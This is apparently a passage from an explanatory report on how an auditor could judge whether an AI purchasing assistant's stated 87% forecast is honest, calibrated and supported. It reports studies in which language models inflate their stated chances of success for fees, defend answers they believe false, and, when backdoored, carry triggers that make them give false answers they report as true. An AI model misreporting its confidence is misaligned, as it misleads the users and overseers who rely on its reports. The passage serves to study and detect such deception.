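The user should delegate only if the agent's chance of success is above 60%. The agent gets its fee even if it fails. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how often it gets tasks it can do well, and she sees how it performs only if she delegates.

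Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium, which means that it can't last once the agent responds to its incentives:

1. Suppose the user expects every agent to be honest. She believes any report of 85% and delegates.
2. Honest agents with an 85% chance still fail 15% of the time, so she puts a failure down to bad luck.
3. An agent with a 15% chance can therefore claim 85%, collect the fee and probably fail without damaging its reputation for honesty.
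4. Any agent that cares only about fees will do this, so the user was wrong to expect honesty.

How often the agent exaggerates depends partly on how much it values the second round. Suppose the user would stop trusting it after one failure. A false claim of 85% earns the fee now but fails 85% of the time, and a failure loses the next fee. If the current round has weight δ and the next has weight 1 − δ, the agent does best by always exaggerating when δ is greater than 0.85(1 − δ), which means δ is above about 46%. With a lower δ, it exaggerates some of the time. If its reputation is strong enough to survive a failure, it exaggerates every time.

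#### What the model did

Arghal and colleagues gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. The prompt stated the model's true chance of success, so the model couldn't misreport out of ignorance. They asked it for about 4,000 reports across 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight on the current round.

When its chance was 15%, the model claimed 85% in 56% of cases. It exaggerated at least half the time in 75 of the 100 combinations. When its chance was 85%, it said so 98.3% of the time. It exaggerated less than the theory predicts, partly because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate. In the situations where always exaggerating was the only equilibrium, it exaggerated 72% of the time.

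If 80% of such an agent's tasks are easy, its claims of 85% come true about 76% of the time, but if only 20% are easy, they come true about 36% of the time and the user would do better to ignore them. Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who took every report at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. Even a user who knew exactly how often the agent exaggerated could recover only 29% of that loss, because the reports no longer separate easy tasks from hard ones well enough.

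The prompt described the model as "STRATEGIC", said that such an agent's reports needn't match the truth, and instructed it to maximise its payoff. The experiment is good evidence that this model will misstate a probability available to it when someone gives it a motive and permission to do so. It is much weaker evidence of how an assistant would behave if its instructions mentioned neither.

A second test used real multiple-choice mathematics questions, for which the model had to estimate its own chance of being right. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 percentage points outside the game and by 19 points inside it. Inside the game, its confidence also predicted less well which answers were right. When the model stated at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game but only 74% inside it. The prompt again called the model strategic.

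An auditor can run the same comparison on the supplier forecast by deleting any lines in the saved instructions that mention commissions, bookings or customer retention, then rerunning the forecast. A drop from 87% to 70% would suggest that the incentive raised the number, provided the deleted text contained no evidence about the delivery.

### Confidence in deceptive answers

Deleting the instructions won't help if the model learned to exaggerate during training. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) separately asked models how likely their answers were to be true and how firmly they could defend them if challenged. The researchers call the first reply reported belief and the second commitment.

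The main tests used three open models: Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash. In some tests the prompt told the model to give a false answer. In others the model faced conflicting pressures, such as a commercial motive, but nobody asked it to lie. Another model read each response's reasoning and answer to judge whether it was deceptive.

When the models gave false answers on instruction, their reported belief averaged between 5% and 12%. Their commitment was much higher, and telling them to sound as certain as possible raised it further. For Qwen on one set of scenarios, that instruction raised commitment from 44% to 85%, while reported belief stayed between 5% and 7%. In 78% of cases, people who compared two deceptive answers without seeing the scores said they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment.

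Qwen and GLM showed the same pattern when nobody had asked them to lie. Reported belief was 22 to 49 points lower in deceptive answers than in others, but commitment was only 2 to 18 points lower. Using low reported belief to identify deceptive answers gave an AUC of 0.72 to 0.88. The headline AUC of 0.99 comes from a test that also included instructed lies, and may partly reflect differences between the prompts.

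Reported belief also stayed fairly low when the researchers showed a model its answer in a new session, without the original instructions. The auditor could try a similar test on the supplier forecast by showing the assistant the three reports and its own forecast in a new session, then asking how likely a delay is and, separately, how firmly it would defend its number. If the assistant answers 65% to the first question but strongly defends 87%, the auditor would have reason to suspect misreporting.

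A reply of 87% to both questions would not show that the system reported honestly. Asad and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to give false answers whenever an irrelevant trigger appeared, such as a woman's name. On average, the versions of Gemma and Qwen with that trigger reported an 84% and 87% probability, respectively, that their false answers were true. This version of Qwen's reported beliefs distinguished false answers from true ones no better than chance. Training had apparently changed what the model reported as true as well as the answers it gave.

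### Rewards when nobody will know the outcome

If the company cancels an order, the forecast can't be scored because there is no delivery to check it against. For such cases, economists have designed rewards that depend on how reports compare with one another.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction in 2005. The method treats each participant's answer as evidence about what another participant will answer. Suppose two assistants each read a different supplier report, both reports are right 65% of the time, and the chance of a delay is 50%. If the first report predicts a delay, the chance that the second does too is 0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5%. If the first predicts an on-time delivery, the chance that the second predicts a delay is 45.5%. Each assistant tells the company what its report predicted. The company turns the first assistant's answer into a forecast of the second assistant's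 answer, and pays according to the forecast's Brier score.

If the second assistant is honest, the first has an expected score of 0.248 when it tells the truth and 0.256 when it lies. Lower is better, so honesty is an equilibrium, but only by a small margin. Both assistants could instead say "late" every time without reading anything. The company would give each such answer a 54.5% chance, and it would always occur, so they would score 0.207, better than if they reported the evidence honestly. Later versions of peer prediction try to make such empty agreement less profitable, usually by comparing answers across many tasks.

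In the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, many people each give an answer and predict how others will answer. They earn points for accurate predictions and for answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose 60% of respondents say that a cancelled delivery would have been late, but everyone predicted 70%. Answering "late" then earns ln(0.6/0.7) ≈ −0.15, and answering "on time" earns ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.29, although it is the minority answer.

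The idea is that people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who privately believes the delivery would have been on time expects that view to be more common than others predict, so stating it honestly seems to be their best strategy. The proof needs many respondents who start from the same assumptions and draw the same conclusions from the same evidence. It shows only that honesty is one equilibrium, and respondents who coordinate may have others.

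These methods are also harder to apply to AI models, because models often share mistakes. If they all count copied reports as independent, a reward based on agreement will favor that error. The company would also have to collect the other models' reports when the assistant makes its forecast, since an auditor can't add a reward afterward.

### What good incentives say about the 87%

Knowing the assistant's incentives gives the auditor a better initial estimate of how likely the forecast is to be honest, before testing the forecast itself. A forecast is honest here if the assistant stated the number it would have given with nothing at stake.

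Suppose experience with similar systems suggests that 90% of forecasts are honest when the developer trained with a sound proper score and the vendor gains nothing from bookings, but only 50% are honest when the vendor earns a commission and tunes the model on sales. The auditor then finds that the assistant gives 65% in a new session, which is five times as likely if the 87% was a misreport as if it was honest. This finding lowers the odds of honesty from 9:1 to 9:5 for the first system, a probability of 64%, and from 1:1 to 1:5 for the second, a probability of 17%.

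In practice, nobody has such percentages for AI purchasing assistants, so the auditor would have to estimate them and say so.

Even strong evidence that a system is honest does not show that its stated confidence is correct. A proper score rewards a model on average for distinguishing copied reports from independent ones, but the model may never have learned to do so. An assistant with perfect incentives could therefore honestly state 87% when the correct figure is 65%, and an assistant whose vendor earned a commission on every standby might still state 65%.

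## Reaching a verdict on one decision

Any of these checks can be wrong, and their results may conflict, but the auditor still has to reach a finding on the 87%. The auditor can describe the result for each standard as contradicted, consistent or undetermined. "Contradicted" means the check gave a figure that differed from 87% by more than the margin the auditor set beforehand. "Consistent" means the check could have detected a difference that large but didn't. "Undetermined" covers everything else, including checks that nobody could run.

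The table shows the strongest finding available at each level of access. Each row adds to the access in the row above. The table assumes that the company saved the documents and knows the outcomes of many earlier forecasts.

| Access | Calibration (past forecasts as a group) | Faithfulness | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Contradicted or consistent | Undetermined | Contradicted or consistent |
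| Text with token probabilities | No change | Contradicted or consistent, but only for token probability | No change |
| Replay with changed evidence | No change | Contradicted or consistent, for repeated answers too | Contradicted or consistent, with a likely cause |
| Full access to weights and training records | No change | Contradicted or consistent if several methods agree, otherwise undetermined | As above, with a check on what the model learned in training |

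Calibration depends on outcomes, so more access to the model adds little, and the result describes a group of decisions at every level of access. Auditors can't determine support if the saved documents are lost, even with full access to the weights. Access matters most for checking faithfulness, but those checks also produce the most false alarms.

### What one flag is worth

Suppose 5% of a system's reports of its confidence are unfaithful. A check flags 70% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. For 1,000 reports, that gives:

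| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Faithful | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

Of the 130 flagged reports, 35 are unfaithful. A flag is useful evidence because it raises the probability that a report is unfaithful from 5% to about 27%, but an auditor who treated every flag as proof of misreporting would be wrong almost three times in four.

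The probability that a flagged report is unfaithful depends heavily on how common unfaithful reports are. If 1% of all reports were unfaithful, the probability would be 7%, and if 20% were, it would be 64%. The auditor can avoid guessing this share by reporting the flag's likelihood ratio, 0.70/0.10 = 7, which doesn't depend on it.

### Adding a second check

A second check with the same error rates helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first one's. On average, both checks would then flag 24.5 of the 50 unfaithful reports and 9.5 of the 950 faithful ones, so a report with two flags would have a 72% chance of being unfaithful.

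The benefit shrinks quickly if the checks share errors. Suppose the second check simply repeats the first one's result in some share of cases, right or wrong, and is independent in the others:

| Share of results repeated | Probability that a report with two flags is unfaithful |
|---|---|
| 0% | 72% |
| 50% | 36% |
| 80% | 30% |
| 100% | 27% |

An auditor who multiplies the ratios of overlapping checks makes the same mistake as an assistant that counts copied reports as separate evidence. Two probes trained on the same questions probably share many errors. A rerun without the sales instructions is more likely to fail for a different reason, such as random variation between runs.

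To measure how often the two checks make the same errors, the auditor can run both on reports known to be faithful. If each check wrongly flags 10% of these reports and the errors are independent, both would flag about 1%. If the second check instead repeats the first check's result 80% of the time, both would flag about 8%. However, reports known to be faithful or unfaithful are hard to obtain. A developer can instruct a model to misreport, but a check that catches those cases may miss a model that learned to misreport in training.

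If an independent second check doesn't flag the report, the probability that it is unfaithful falls from 27% to 11%. The auditor should therefore list every check, including those that don't flag the report. Even if the report is faithful, ten independent checks would flag it at least once about 65% of the time.

### Likelihood ratios in forensic science

Forensic scientists also have to report on single cases, such as whether a footprint came from a particular shoe. In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic Science Activities* (2026) recommends comparing two propositions, typically the prosecution's and the defense's. The expert reports how much more probable the observations would be if one were true than if the other were. The court decides which proposition is more likely true, because that depends on all the evidence.

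Confusing these two questions is the prosecutor's fallacy. In the example above, it would mean reading a ratio of 7 as odds of 7 to 1 that the report is unfaithful, which would be a probability of 88% instead of 27%.

The guidance includes a verbal scale, shown here with examples from an audit. The flags come from independent checks with the error rates above.

| Likelihood ratio | How much more probable the observations are | Example |
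|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | No more probable, so they don't help | The on-time delivery, for 65% against 87% (2.7) |
| 3–10 | Slightly more probable | One flag (7) |
| 10–100 | More probable | Two flags (49) |
| 100–1,000 | Much more probable | Three flags (343) |
| 1,000–10,000 | Very much more probable | Four flags (about 2,400) |

Several of the guidance's other rules would suit an AI audit:

- Before testing, experts estimate how probable each result would be under each proposition. If the ratio would be close to 1 whatever the result, they should tell the client that the test may not help. Trying to judge faithfulness from text alone would fail this test.
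- Experts who have only limited data should give the ratio as an order of magnitude. Those relying on experience alone should say so and use words.
- Before combining results, experts should consider whether the observations are independent, to avoid counting the same evidence twice.
- Experts should leave questions such as dishonesty and gross negligence to the court. An auditor can similarly report that a number was 22 points too high without deciding whether the vendor is liable.

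The guidance also warns against the phrase "consistent with" when only one side has given its account, because the findings may fit the alternative just as well. An auditor who calls the 87% consistent should name the alternative tested and say how likely the check was to detect it.

#### Criticisms

Lund and Iyer (2016), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, argue that no single number can be a definitive weight of evidence, because different assumptions can fit the same data and give different ratios. For example, if the check behind the flag wrongly flags 5% of faithful reports instead of 10%, its ratio is 14 and the probability of unfaithfulness is 42%. If it wrongly flags 20%, the ratio is 3.5 and the probability is 16%. *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"* (2018), which replies to a later version of their paper, says they misunderstand the method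 but agrees that decision-makers shouldn't accept an expert's ratio without further thought.

Verbal scales match words to numbers arbitrarily, as Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025) point out in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*. "Much more probable" means a likelihood ratio of 100 to 1,000 on the Regulator's scale, but 1,000 to 10,000 on one they adapt from European guidance. They reviewed 17 papers on how well laypeople understand such evidence and couldn't identify a best format. They also cite a study in which handwriting examiners estimated how common certain features were and were off by 20 percentage points on average. An auditor's unaided guess at a check's error rates might be no more accurate.

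Words can reverse the effect of evidence. An article published by the US National Association of Science Writers describes an experiment in which a ratio of 4.5 made mock jurors think a defendant slightly more likely to be guilty. When the report instead called the evidence "weak or limited", they thought guilt less likely than they had before seeing any evidence. Calling a flag "weak evidence of misreporting" might similarly reassure the company, so the auditor should also give the ratio.

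### Standards for intelligence estimates

US intelligence agencies evaluate their reports by a standard close to the supported probability. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence oversees the agencies, and its *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysts to make the most accurate judgments possible from the available information and the known gaps in it. It also defines "likely" as 55% to 80% and "very likely" as 80% to 95%. By those definitions, the assistant called a delay very likely when one report and two copies of it made the delay only likely.

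The Senate Intelligence Committee took a similar approach in 2004, when it reviewed prewar estimates of Iraq's weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, the committee found that the available information had indicated that Iraq's aluminum tubes were for conventional rockets, not for a nuclear program as the estimate said. But the committee said that, based on the information it had received, it was reasonable to estimate that Iraq still had a small force of Scud-type missiles. In its conclusions, reproduced by the website OnTheIssues, the committee noted that the agencies had openly said they had no direct evidence of the missiles.

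#### One judgment, two verdicts

A more recent dispute resembles the supplier case. In 2016 US agencies judged that Russian President Vladimir Putin had aspired to help Donald Trump win the presidential election. The CIA and FBI expressed high confidence, while the National Security Agency expressed moderate confidence. "Confidence" here means how solid the basis for a judgment is. ODNI's standards distinguish this from the probability of an event.

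The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) concluded that high confidence in one of the assessment's judgments was not justified and that moderate confidence was more appropriate. The assessment defined high confidence as generally meaning high-quality information from multiple sources, but it emphasized only one classified report for this judgment. The reviewers didn't dispute the report's quality, and their finding on confidence doesn't imply that the judgment was false.

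The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* had reached a different verdict in 2020, finding the differing confidence levels justified and properly represented. The definition may have allowed both verdicts, since "generally" permits exceptions.

A paper by the National Intelligence University (2024), written in 2019, criticizes confidence levels more broadly. It says that ODNI's standards never defined them, that agencies applied different criteria, and that the factors behind a confidence level matter just as much for the probability itself. For example, it argues that calling an invasion almost certain while having low confidence in that judgment is nonsensical.

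An auditor can avoid some of this trouble by comparing the stated 87% with a calculated probability. It would still help to state separately how reliable the calculation is, for example: "The evidence supports 65%. We calculated this from documents that the vendor saved but nobody has verified."

People may also dispute who should conduct the review. The CIA (2026) announced in February that it was retracting or substantially revising 19 past reports that the President's Intelligence Advisory Board had identified. *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) objected that such judgments belong to intelligence professionals and described the board's members as political appointees. A company and its AI vendor have opposing interests in an audit, so they should agree on the auditor and the acceptable margin of error before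 a dispute arises.

### The finding in the supplier case

The auditor's finding could read:

> The assistant stated an 87% probability of a late delivery. This is consistent with treating the three reports as independent, which would give 86.5%. But the second and third reports were copies of the first, so together the three support only 65%. Whether the assistant should have stated 65% depends on whether the material available to it showed the copying. The delivery was on time, but that does not affect this finding.

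The verdict on support then follows from the saved record:

| What the assistant's material showed | Supported probability | Verdict on the 87% |
|---|---|---|
| All three reports had the same byline and paragraphs | 65% | Contradicted, 22 points too high |
| The reports looked somewhat alike, leaving a 20% chance of copying | 82% | 5 points too high, so contradicted only if the agreed margin is smaller |
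| The reports were independent, as far as anyone could tell from good evidence | 86.5% | Consistent |
| Unknown, because the company saved only links | Unknown | Undetermined |

The other two standards remain undetermined, because the case includes no track record and no measurement of internal confidence. A single flag from the check described above would not change that.

The auditor also doesn't know how the assistant arrived at 87%, or whether it had learned something in training that justified a figure above 65%.

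The 65% figure assumes that such reports are right 65% of the time. If they were right 75% of the time, one report with two copies would support 75% confidence, and the assistant's 87% would be 12 points too high instead of 22. Without other evidence, 87% would be justified only if the original report came from a source that is right 87% of the time.
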